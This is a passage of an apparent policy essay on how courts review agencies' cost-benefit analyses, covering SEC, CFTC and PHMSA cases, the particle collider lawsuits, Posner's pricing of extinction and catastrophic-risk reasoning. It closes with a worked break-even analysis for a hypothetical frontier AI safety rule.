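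Two years later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) won a similar case. After the 2008 financial crisis, it required mutual funds and similar companies to register and report to it if they traded more than a limited amount of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The CFTC had no reliable source of information on this trading, and it wanted the data partly to help it and the Financial Stability Oversight Council notice dangers to the financial system. The CFTC's statute requires it to "consider the costs and benefits" of a rule in light of five factors, including protection of the public, the integrity of futures markets and sound risk management.

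In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013), the challengers argued that the SEC already regulated these funds, so the new rule added nothing. Judge Sentelle disagreed because the CFTC had examined the SEC's rules and explained what was missing. The SEC itself had said it had no "comprehensive and systematic approach" to derivatives. The new forms would collect information that the SEC did not, and only the CFTC could punish violations of its own statute and rules. Sentelle thought this was enough to justify the rule's marginal benefit. He and another judge on the panel had also decided *Business Roundtable*, so a change of judges does not easily explain the different result.

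Sentelle also let the CFTC postpone part of the cost analysis. The agency was still working with the SEC to align some disclosure requirements, and the court said the CFTC did not have to consider "hypothetical costs that may never arise." Judge Collyer later refused to let the council postpone considering cost in *MetLife*. The two rulings are compatible if what matters is whether the agency has already committed itself. The CFTC had not yet adopted the disclosure requirements and would have to consider their costs before it did, whereas the council had already designated MetLife, which required the Federal Reserve to regulate it.

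### Benefits that nobody can measure

The CFTC did not put a number on the value of its data. To do so, it would have had to predict what the data would reveal, how regulators would respond and whether their response would prevent a crisis. The court excused the omission. FindKnowDo's *Important Victory for CFTC in ICI and Chamber of Commerce v. CFTC* quotes the opinion's explanation that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." The court added that when Congress wants a rigorous quantitative analysis, it says so clearly in the statute.

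The D.C. Circuit applied the same principle in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014). Congress had ordered the SEC to make companies investigate and disclose whether certain minerals in their products might be financing armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC estimated that compliance would cost billions of dollars but had no data to quantify the humanitarian benefits. The manufacturers relied on *Business Roundtable*. The court upheld the economic analysis but struck down part of the disclosure requirement on free speech grounds. The SEC was in an unusually strong position because Congress had already decided that the rule was worth having. An agency that chooses to regulate under a general power would have to make that case itself.

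Neither decision lets an agency avoid numbers merely by calling a benefit unquantifiable. The SEC tried this with a 2023 rule on share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own stock. The rule required companies to report their daily purchases once a quarter and explain why they made them, so that investors could tell whether managers were buying undervalued shares or trying to increase their own pay.

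In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023), Judge Smith of the Fifth Circuit rejected the challengers' claim that the SEC must quantify whenever it can. The statute told the SEC only to "consider" economic effects, and qualitative analysis is one way to do that. But the SEC had said that it quantified effects "wherever possible" and had asked the public for help. The challengers suggested that the SEC use existing databases to find out how often executives' pay depended on earnings per share, repeat a British study of buybacks that triggered bonuses, or examine how investors reacted to more frequent disclosure in other countries. The SEC considered none of these methods. Smith concluded that this failure left the SEC without its only reason for relying on a qualitative analysis.

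The SEC relied on *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that agencies have no general duty to conduct their own studies. In that case, the Federal Communications Commission had repeatedly asked for better data and received none. Smith concluded that the decision excused agencies from creating data but did not excuse them from considering data they were offered. An agency regulating against an unprecedented disaster can therefore defend a decision based on the evidence it has if it asks for evidence on the probability and nobody can supply any. The decision would be much harder to defend if a company submitted a credible model and the agency did not respond.

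The SEC had also never shown that improper buybacks were a real problem, arguing instead that the mere possibility of them left investors uncertain. Smith answered that concern about uncertainty should depend on both the probability and the magnitude of the uncertain event. The SEC's theory satisfied the First Amendment, which required only a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical," but it was not enough to support the rule's claimed benefits.

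An opponent of a rule meant to prevent an unprecedented disaster would probably quote this passage. The agency could reply that buybacks are common, so the SEC could have looked for improper ones, whereas an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to examine. But the agency would still need some evidence that the danger is real.

The Fifth Circuit left the buyback rule in place and gave the SEC 30 days to correct it. On day 22 the SEC asked for more time, without saying how much, and the court refused. The court vacated the rule on December 19, 2023, in a second opinion by Smith in *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. An agency that waits until it has lost in court to try to quantify a difficult benefit may therefore have very little time to do it.

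### Why some rules survived

The table compares the reasons the agencies gave for leaving figures out.

| Rule and year of decision | Statutory duty | Agency's reason for missing figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' candidates, 2011 | Consider efficiency, competition and capital formation | No adequate reason | Vacated |
| Derivatives data, 2013 | Consider costs and benefits under five factors | Nobody could measure the value of the data | Upheld |
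| Congo minerals, 2014 | Same as 2011 | No data on the humanitarian effects | Analysis upheld |
| Pipeline valves, 2023 | Benefits must justify costs | No detailed projection of accidents | Vacated for gathering pipelines |
| Share buybacks, 2023 | Same as 2011 | Effects unquantifiable, despite three suggested methods | Vacated after failed correction |
| Pipeline repairs, 2024 | Benefits must justify costs | Claimed no new costs, or did not discuss them | Four of five standards vacated at least in part |

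Statutory wording matters but does not explain all the results, since the SEC lost twice and won once under the same wording. PHMSA had a more demanding duty, and Ginsburg expected it to explain why it could not reasonably quantify a benefit. Yet most of its mistakes, such as denying a cost that its own rule created, would have been risky under any statute that requires agencies to consider costs.

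The quality of the agency's explanation distinguishes the cases better. The CFTC, and the SEC in the minerals case, gave reasons specific to the benefit they could not measure. PHMSA's reason would have excused almost any agency from estimating almost any benefit, and the comments the SEC had requested in the buyback case undermined its reason there. The CFTC also explained what its rule would add to existing regulation, which the SEC had failed to do for mutual funds in 2011.

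Even when an agency can't measure one part of a benefit, it should estimate the others. PHMSA could have estimated how often pipelines rupture, even if the damage was hard to predict. For a disaster with no historical record, the agency may be unable to estimate the probability, but it can offer a break-even analysis instead. If a data-collection rule cost $10 million a year and a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion, the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a crisis by 1 in 100,000.

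### How often courts look, and whether it helps

Courts seem to examine this kind of analysis fairly rarely. Bull and Ellig (2018), in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, studied 33 federal appeals court opinions from the previous 30 years, or about one a year. Based on figures in their earlier paper, agencies published about 50 economically significant rules a year between 2008 and 2013. The 33 opinions may not be all of them, but even several times as many would cover only a small share of the rules. Congress required PHMSA to do cost-benefit analysis in 1996, and GPA Midstream, one of the trade associations in the valve case, describes its 2023 victory as the first successful challenge to the agency's analysis.

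Securities rules have attracted more lawsuits recently. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Historic Pace of SEC Rulemaking and Litigation* counts 109 final rules under four SEC chairs. Opponents had sued over 16 of them, and courts had overturned six. Nine of the lawsuits and three of the losses came under Gary Gensler, whose agenda the committee strongly criticized. These figures include challenges on any ground, not just economic analysis. Challenges to economic analysis continue at other agencies. In its *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion for Stay* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce defended a trial court's ruling against a Federal Trade Commission rule, partly by arguing that the agency had not reasonably analysed costs and benefits.

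How closely courts check an agency's analysis depends heavily on the statute. In the 33 opinions, Bull and Ellig found that courts looked much more closely where Congress had listed specific costs and benefits or told the agency which option to choose, as it did for asbestos. Where a statute used only "consider" or another vague term, some courts were just as strict and others deferred almost completely. The contrasting results in the SEC cases fit this pattern.

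To find out whether agencies respond, Bull and Ellig used Mercatus Center reviewers' scores for 130 economically significant rules that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. One score measured the quality of the agency's analysis, and the other measured how far the agency claimed to have used it. Both tended to be higher where the statute gave more specific instructions about economic factors. Analysis of benefits and costs was also more thorough where an appeals court had previously reviewed the agency's analysis for a similar rule under the same or an earlier version of the statute.

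This is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that judicial review encourages better analysis. Congress may write detailed economic instructions mostly for subjects where costs and benefits are easy to measure, and agencies that companies often sue may employ more economists for other reasons. The sample also leaves out independent agencies such as the SEC and CFTC. A higher score means a more thorough document, but the rule itself may be no better.

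In their 2017 paper, Bull and Ellig read 42 cases in which courts had assessed some part of an agency's analysis. They found that judges had competently identified serious flaws, with no clear bias for or against regulation when they sent rules back, and that agencies often did better afterwards. These findings run against some of the fears of critics of judicial review, who worry that judges without economic training will misunderstand the analysis, delay rules or follow their own policy preferences. But judges examined some analyses more closely than others, so an agency could not be sure what standard it had to meet.

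They propose amending the Administrative Procedure Act to require agencies to analyze the problem, the reasonable alternatives and the costs and benefits of each, using the best evidence in the record. This would make judicial review of most rules more predictable. For an unprecedented disaster, the best evidence might still be a few experts' estimates that differ a hundredfold, and a court would have to decide whether the agency had used them reasonably.

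## The particle collider suits and the limits of expected value

A company that has to pay for a safety rule can easily challenge it in court. People who fear an extremely unlikely disaster have a harder time, as two residents of Hawaii found when they sued to stop a physics experiment they thought might destroy the Earth.

### Dismissed before the physics

CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory, built and runs the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border that smashes subatomic particles together at nearly the speed of light. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and the U.S. agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They alleged that the collisions might create a black hole, a strangelet (a hypothetical lump of matter that turns whatever it touches into more of itself) or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with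 a single magnetic pole), and that any of these could consume the planet. They argued that NEPA, the statute behind the nuclear cases, had required the agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement.

NEPA covers only "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that the American contribution to the collider was not one. The agencies had paid $531 million of a construction cost of $5.84 billion, or about 9 percent, and an earlier court had found 10 percent too little. Gillmor held that she could not count money the agencies had only budgeted for the collider's operation. The United States also had no vote on CERN's council and no say in how CERN ran the machine. She therefore concluded that she lacked jurisdiction. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more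 than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in the political process.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010 on a different ground, that Wagner lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an actual or threatened injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. According to the ruling, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), Wagner failed on all three points. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear is not an injury. The U.S. government did not control the collider, so its failure to write an impact statement could not cause the destruction of the Earth. A ruling in his favour would not have affected CERN, which he had never properly served with the lawsuit.

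The points about CERN are hard to dispute. The first point comes closest to a judgment about the danger, but the judges based it on what Wagner had alleged and did not discuss the physics. Plaintiffs must show a "credible threat" to get into court, yet whether the threat is credible is the main thing they want the court to decide. The nuclear and gas-train challengers got past this stage, but for a more speculative disaster, courts are more likely to hear a claim that an agency took too many precautions than a claim that it took too few.

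### When the agency runs the experiment

Wagner had already sued twice over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which the Department of Energy operates at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. No court reviewed the risk in either suit. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, uses the Brookhaven collider to argue that agencies are bad at judging the dangers of their own projects. When they regulate companies, the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Brookhaven's safety panel, by contrast, wrote of a "comfortable margin of error" in a model that could only limit the chance of destroying the Earth to 1 in 10,000 or less. That figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, and the panel had other grounds for thinking the collider safe. Still, "comfortable" was a strange word for such a limit, and the panel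 removed it after Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected.

Johnson blames incentives and psychology. The scientists who run an experiment share its risks with everyone else but get far more of the benefit. A manager who delays a project suffers for it immediately, whereas the harm from going ahead may appear decades later. People also tend to dismiss disasters they have never seen. In 1997 NASA launched Cassini, a Saturn probe carrying 72 pounds of plutonium, on a route that would take it close to the Earth two years later. NASA put the chance that a software error would make it hit the Earth at 3 in 1 trillion. Cassini passed safely, but within weeks NASA lost a Mars probe because some of its software used English units instead of metric.

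Johnson therefore wants courts to review such experiments without deferring to the agency, but only when a small trigger could cause irreversible catastrophe. Congress could authorize such review, or judges could read the Administrative Procedure Act as already allowing it. His model is a 1946 decision that stopped a coal mine from removing the pillars of coal beneath a railway. The appeals court accepted that the odds were against a fatal landslide, but wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also forbid running the trains. The result is easier to defend on the facts of the case because, according to Johnson (2009) in *The Black Hole Case*, the trial judge had found that slippage was possible and even probable.

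The legal scholar Cass Sunstein believes that experts are less prone to these errors than the public. Johnson replies that studies have found only small differences between experts and others, and that experts are more overconfident. Some people would argue that Congress can stop a dangerous project, but Johnson thinks politicians have little reason to prevent a disaster that would probably happen after they leave office.

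Another objection is that judges do not understand particle physics. Johnson answers that they can still examine how the scientists reached their conclusion: how new the theory is, whether the work contains mistakes, whether the group discouraged dissent, and who stood to gain. Judges are used to such questions, but the answers only help them decide how far to trust a safety claim, not how likely the disaster is. Almost any ambitious experiment also relies on new theory and on scientists who want it to go ahead. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* calls the Hawaii suit an attempt at a "judicial veto" of valuable research. Johnson shares some of this concern, because if courts stopped every experiment they could not follow, frivolous objectors could halt any sufficiently complicated science.

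A company could not easily use Johnson's argument to demand stricter review of a safety rule, because Johnson thinks agencies can regulate others well. His argument counts more against the company's own safety claims, since a developer that assesses its own product has much the same incentives as Brookhaven.

### Posner's price for the human race

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to the Brookhaven collider in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. Johnson explains that Posner valued each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future generations. Posner assumed a 1-in-10-million chance each year that the collider would destroy the Earth, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year. This expected loss should be compared with yearly costs and benefits, and Posner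 (2006) makes the same point about tsunami protection in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. He estimated that over ten years, after discounting, the collider would produce $2.1 billion in research benefits, $1.7 billion in costs and $500 million in expected losses, for a net loss of $100 million.

Posner admitted that he had plucked the research benefit, $250 million a year, "out of the air". When Johnson changes it to $350 million and the value of a life to $35,000, the collider has a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Changing the assumed probability of disaster can alter the result just as easily. The table leaves Posner's other figures unchanged.

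| Assumed yearly chance of destroying the Earth | Expected loss over ten years | Net benefit of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $5 billion | −$4.6 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 20 million | $250 million | +$150 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $5 million | +$395 million |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 million from 1 in 20 million, yet the collider would close under the first estimate and stay open under the second. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, quotes a satire in which an invented chance of an attack by moon men justifies blowing up the moon, and observes that Posner uses much the same method. An invented probability can also justify running the experiment. Stephen Hawking called the Large Hadron Collider vital if humanity is not to stagnate and eventually die out. If collider research had a 1-in-10-million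 chance each year of saving the human race, that would cancel Posner's $60 million.

The price of extinction is no more reliable. Posner valued each life at $50,000 because he thought people would pay disproportionately little to avoid tiny risks. Johnson objects that an unlikely death is just as bad as a likely one. At $13 million a life, six billion people would be worth $78 quadrillion, and the collider's yearly risk would cost $7.8 billion instead of $60 million. Reason magazine reports a talk in which Posner priced the deaths of 100 million Americans in a bioterrorist attack at $1 quadrillion, more than his minimum for everyone on Earth. Johnson also tries counting every year of human life until the sun destroys the planet in about five billion years, and gets $3.87 septillion. A 1-in-10-million chance of losing that would cost $387 quadrillion a year, thousands of times the world's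 annual output.

In Posner's defence, he deliberately chose a low price for extinction and what he considered a greatly exaggerated value for the research, so that a negative result would be convincing. But this doesn't help if his probability was far too high. The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard's experimental particle physicists whether his calculation was on target, and reported that they unanimously said no. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, found Posner's framework thin and unevenly applied, but was persuaded that such risks deserve more serious study. The calculation is more useful as a break-even analysis. On Posner's other figures, the collider breaks even at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 12.5 million, and physicists could debate whether the actual risk is above or below that.

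### Fanaticism

Suppose an official can fund either an air pollution programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives or research with a tiny chance of preventing a bioweapon from killing everyone. If extinction is bad enough, the research has the higher expected value however small its chance of success. Phillips-Robins calls this the problem of fanaticism. In the extreme case, merely suggesting that an action might end humanity would be enough to stop it.

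This reasoning is difficult to reject without creating another problem. Suppose a measure is certain to save one life. Most people would accept cutting the chance of success by a tenth of its current value if that doubled the number of lives saved, and the same trade would look just as good the next time. After 100 such trades, the chance of success is about 1 in 38,000 and the number of lives is greater than 10^30. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was the first bad one. Phillips-Robins uses a similar sequence to show that ignoring tiny probabilities has a drawback.

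One reply is that the world does not contain that many lives. If a measure can save at most the eight billion people now alive, the doubling stops after about 33 trades, when the chance of success is still 3 percent. The chance would end up smaller if it fell faster with each trade, but a limit on the lives at stake still limits how small a chance can matter. This reply is weaker for extinction, because counting future generations raises the limit enormously.

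Another reply is that precautions can also carry a small risk of catastrophe. Research on dangerous viruses might start a pandemic or help stop one. An agency that counts the small chance of disaster from allowing the research should also count the small chance of disaster from banning it. There is no reason to expect the two to cancel exactly, but considering both makes the result less likely to depend on a single frightening scenario.

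### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman identified a problem that can arise even without far-fetched stories. It depends on fat tails, where extreme outcomes are much more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins gives the example of the American stock market, which rose 50 percent in its best month between 1871 and 2021. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the expected rise in the best month would be about 16 percent.

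The climate may behave similarly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates imply a 5 percent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of warming much above six degrees, but with a fat tail, the chance of exceeding ten degrees could be more than 1 percent.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that the expected loss from a catastrophic risk is infinite if the tail of the probability distribution is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people become poorer. The theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the risk.

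For example, at the 2023 circular's elasticity of 1.4, each tenfold fall in consumption multiplies hardship, measured as c^(−0.4), by about 2.5. The table compares a thin tail, in which each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the last, with a fat tail, in which it is half as likely.

| Consumption falls to | Hardship | Chance, thin tail | Hardship × chance | Chance, fat tail | Hardship × chance |
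|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 1/100 | 6.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0006 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0032 |
| 1/1,000 | 15.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.0040 |
| 1/10,000 | 39.8 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00004 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.0050 |

As the table continues, the total stays finite with the thin tail, where each row adds less than the one before, but grows without limit with the fat tail, where each row adds more.

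Phillips-Robins answers that no real loss is infinite. Extinction is the worst case, and people regularly accept small risks of death in exchange for things they value. An analyst can therefore end the table at some point, but where it ends affects the answer. With the fat tail, the first two rows add up to 0.0057 and all four to 0.0146. Phillips-Robins thinks an arbitrary limit is still better than giving up, but that the arbitrariness is a reason not to take the result too literally.

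The theorem's infinite result disappears if the tail is thinner or hardship has a maximum, so it does not show that society should spend everything it has on preventing catastrophes. The theorem is also irrelevant to most regulated hazards. An accident at one plant, for example, can kill only a limited number of people, which the agency can usually estimate.

### When the safety argument is wrong

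An estimate of a tiny probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point in *Probing the Improbable*. The full chance of a disaster has two parts:

chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1 billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, then the possibility of a flaw contributes a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, which is 100 times the risk given in the report.

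The collider reports show that such flaws are a realistic concern. A European team concluded that the Brookhaven machine could run safely for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the team had calculated only that the chance of disaster was at most 1 in 500 million each year. If the true chance were that high, the machine would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth over that period. The European and Brookhaven teams agreed that the collider was safe, but each found a substantial weakness in the other's analysis.

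Physicists also changed their reasons for thinking that colliders could not create a dangerous black hole. In 1999 they argued that the machines were too weak to create any black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might be powerful enough if space had extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that any black hole would evaporate, but a leading theorist questioned this in 2004, and CERN later stopped relying on that argument.

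None of these mistakes made a disaster likely, and a flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion. The formula also needs an estimate of the danger if the argument is wrong. If someone invents that number, it can justify forbidding almost anything, just as Posner's can.

A better response is to look for independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1 million. The two Brookhaven analyses were not fully independent, because both relied on cosmic rays, natural particles that sometimes collide at similar energies. An agency should also look for independent arguments for its own case, because a model that predicts a disaster can be as flawed as one that rules it out.

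### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit the loss that an analysis can count. Suppose an agency counts at most the deaths of all 340 million Americans, worth $4.4 quadrillion at $13 million each. To pass, a rule that costs $100 million a year must then reduce the yearly chance of even that disaster by at least 1 in 44 million, however terrible the scenario. The limit is a value judgment, especially if it leaves out foreigners and future generations, so the agency should explain it.

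Society also has a limited amount to spend. According to an American Economic Association research summary, governments should consider all catastrophes together rather than one at a time, as conventional analyses do. If people would give up 10 percent of their consumption to remove each of twelve dangers, they could not afford to remove them all.

Another remedy is to give more weight to prior evidence of what similar measures have achieved. Suppose past measures have each prevented about 10 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of 10. An analyst claims a larger benefit for a new measure of the same kind, and the likely error in the claim is as large as the claim itself. If both distributions are bell curves, the standard formula weights the claim and the past record by the inverse of their variances.

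| Claimed deaths prevented per year | Weight on the claim | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 12 |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10.1 |

The bigger the claim, the less it changes the estimate, and beyond some point a larger claim produces a smaller estimate. Phillips-Robins thinks this is a good reason to expect that outlandish claims will not dominate a careful analysis. But the method can discount large claims too heavily. A bell curve based on ordinary safety measures assigns almost no probability to a very large benefit, and that probability is what the agency and its critics disagree about. The method is most useful when the agency has a record of reasonably comparable cases, and least useful under deep uncertainty.

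An agency could also ignore any risk below a minimum probability. This is easy to apply and would prevent fanaticism, but like the courts' cut-off for "remote and speculative" risks, it ignores the size of the disaster and misses small risks that add up across many sites. A limit on losses is better because the smallest probability that matters then depends on what the rule costs.

Phillips-Robins would start with a cost-benefit analysis, but whenever the result depends on a low probability of an enormous loss, the agency would also have to give a plausible explanation in words of how the disaster could happen and why its rule would help. This is probably the most useful remedy in court, because judges already expect a reasoned explanation and can assess one more easily than a probability of 1 in 10 million. But a real danger can sound absurd because it is unprecedented, and a vivid story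 can make an unfounded danger sound convincing, so the agency needs evidence for each step in its explanation.

The case against the Brookhaven collider would have been weak under this test. Cosmic rays have struck the moon throughout its history, at energies like the collider's, without turning it into strange matter. Kent noted that this evidence comes mostly from iron nuclei, which are much lighter than the collider's gold ones, but nobody had shown that a dangerous strangelet could exist. The case for a rule on laboratories that handle dangerous viruses would be much stronger, because viruses do cause pandemics and, as Johnson notes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has admitted to serious incidents of mishandling influenza and smallpox.

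## A cost-benefit analysis for a frontier AI safety rule

An agency that regulates AI developers has to start from a forecast, whereas one that regulates laboratories can start from the record of past pandemics. Suppose an agency proposes a rule for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Developers would have to test each model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and protect it against theft and misuse. The agency expects this to cost each of ten developers $100 million a year, for a total of $1 billion a year, the level at which the 2003 text of Circular A-4 calls for a formal probability analysis.

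### How much risk the rule must remove

The agency knows the cost better than the benefit, so it can begin with a break-even analysis. At $13.7 million a life, an event that killed 1 million Americans would cost $13.7 trillion. A $1 billion rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that event by about 1 in 14,000. The last column adds to the rule's cost the $30 billion a year in benefits that Americans would lose if it delayed useful AI.

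| American deaths | Loss | Yearly risk reduction needed at $1 billion | Needed at $31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $137 billion | 0.7 percentage points | 23 percentage points |
| 1 million | $13.7 trillion | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 440 |
| 340 million (everyone) | $4.7 quadrillion | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 150,000 |

The agency can add up the benefits from several rows to make its case. Suppose it expects the rule to lower the yearly chance of the smallest event by 0.2 percentage points, of the middle one by 1 in 40,000 and of the largest by 1 in 10 million. Each reduction falls short of its break-even point, but together they are worth $1.08 billion.

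But it would need separate evidence for each. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns that once regulators treat different layers of AI risk as one, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. For instance, evidence that criminals use AI for fraud does little to show that terrorists could use it to start a pandemic.

### What developers would pay

The Commerce Department estimated the burden of a much lighter rule, which it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have covered anyone who used more than 10^26 computational operations to train a model or who acquired a very large computing cluster. They would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions about their security and safety test results. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it estimated the total burden at 5,000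 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year, a thousandth of the cost of the hypothetical rule.

The difference is plausible because the department was estimating the cost of paperwork. Its proposal did not require developers to run new tests or add safeguards. An agency that did require them would have to ask developers what they spend on testers, computing and security, and count only the spending the rule adds beyond what they already spend voluntarily.

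The department classed its proposal as significant under the White House order, but did not put a dollar value on the benefits or estimate any reduction in risk. It argued that the government needed the information for national defence. At a cost of $1 million a year, the reporting would have broken even if it lowered the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 13.7 million. The proposal was based on a 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

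### The share of the danger that the rule removes

The rule would remove only part of the danger, so to calculate the benefit the agency must estimate the size of that part as well as the danger itself. If the chance of the million-death event is 1 in 1,000 a year, a $1 billion rule has to remove 7.3 percent of the danger to break even. At 1 in 10,000 it has to remove 73 percent, and at 1 in 100,000 even eliminating the danger would not cover the rule's cost.

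The agency could estimate in steps what share of the danger the rule would remove. Suppose half of the danger comes from models that the rule covers, and the rest from models beyond its reach, such as those that foreign developers release for anyone to download. Suppose also that the required safeguards would stop 40 percent of the attacks that use covered models, but that developers would have stopped half of those without the rule. The rule then removes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of the danger. These three figures are invented, but an agency could find evidence on each more easily than on the chance of a catastrophe. Testers can measure how often safeguards fail, and companies can document the safeguards they already use.

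### Evidence for the probability

The best-known estimates come from surveys of AI researchers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. An agency could use the survey to show that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but not as a measurement of the risk. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Knowing how to build AI also does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society.

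Individual researchers have made more explicit estimates. In 2020 Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent, by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith put the risk before 2070 at more than 10 percent. An agency that uses such figures in a yearly analysis has to spread each one over the years it covers, as the table does.

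| Source | Event | Stated chance | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% in a century | 1 in 950 |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from AI | Over 10% by 2070 | Over 1 in 470 |
| Jones's baseline assumption | Extinction from AI | 1% in ten years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Engineered pathogen kills 10% of humanity | 7.6% by 2100 | 1 in 950 |

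The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ord and Carlsmith relied on judgment about a technology that did not yet exist, and Jones chose 1 percent as a cautious benchmark in light of what experts had said. The averages may also be wrong for any particular year, since the danger could be concentrated in a short period. Ord and Carlsmith also wrote before today's far more capable models existed, so an agency would need to ask for new estimates.

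Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. Shulman and Thornley reply that an estimate need not be accurate if the risk only has to exceed some low value. This reply works well for extinction when the rule costs $1 billion. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the rule needs to remove only 0.02 percent of it, so the estimate could be hundreds of times too high and the rule would still pass a cost-benefit test. The reply works badly for the million-death event when the rule costs $31 billion, because even completely removing a 1 in 1,000 risk would not produce enough benefit to cover that cost.

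Forecasting platforms have an advantage over surveys because they can score people on questions that resolve soon. The Metaculus figure combines two forecasts: a 33 percent chance that the world's population falls by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 23 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause. If AI assistance accounts for a tenth of that danger, the rule removes a tenth of AI's contribution, and a tenth of Americans would die, the benefit is $4.9 billion a year, enough to cover the compliance cost but not the forgone gains.

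However, nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100 for a long time. Forecasters have also misjudged the speed of AI progress. Shulman and Thornley report that on two of four benchmarks, performance in June 2022 fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90 percent probability ten months earlier. An agency would learn more from forecasts about intermediate steps over the next year or two, such as when a model will pass a given test of biological skill.

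Tests of what models can do provide direct evidence about one link in the chain. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams of researchers role-played planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That was good evidence about the models of the time, but models have since become much more capable, so an agency would need to repeat such tests regularly.

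An agency must combine even a positive result with an estimate of how often people will try. If a serious attempt occurs once every ten years, and a model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, the model adds 1 in 500 to the yearly risk of a successful attempt. The investor Martin Casado has argued that governments should not create new rules for AI until they understand this marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. He is right that a cost-benefit analysis should measure marginal risk, because a rule on AI cannot remove the danger that would exist without AI. But an agency can present a range of estimates without waiting for a settled figure.

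### Pricing imaginary disasters

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. In a 2024 exercise for the federal terrorism insurance programme, the government required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind direction and the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium inside. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar process for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, a separate team of underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and the two would repeat the process as they learned more. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss from each.

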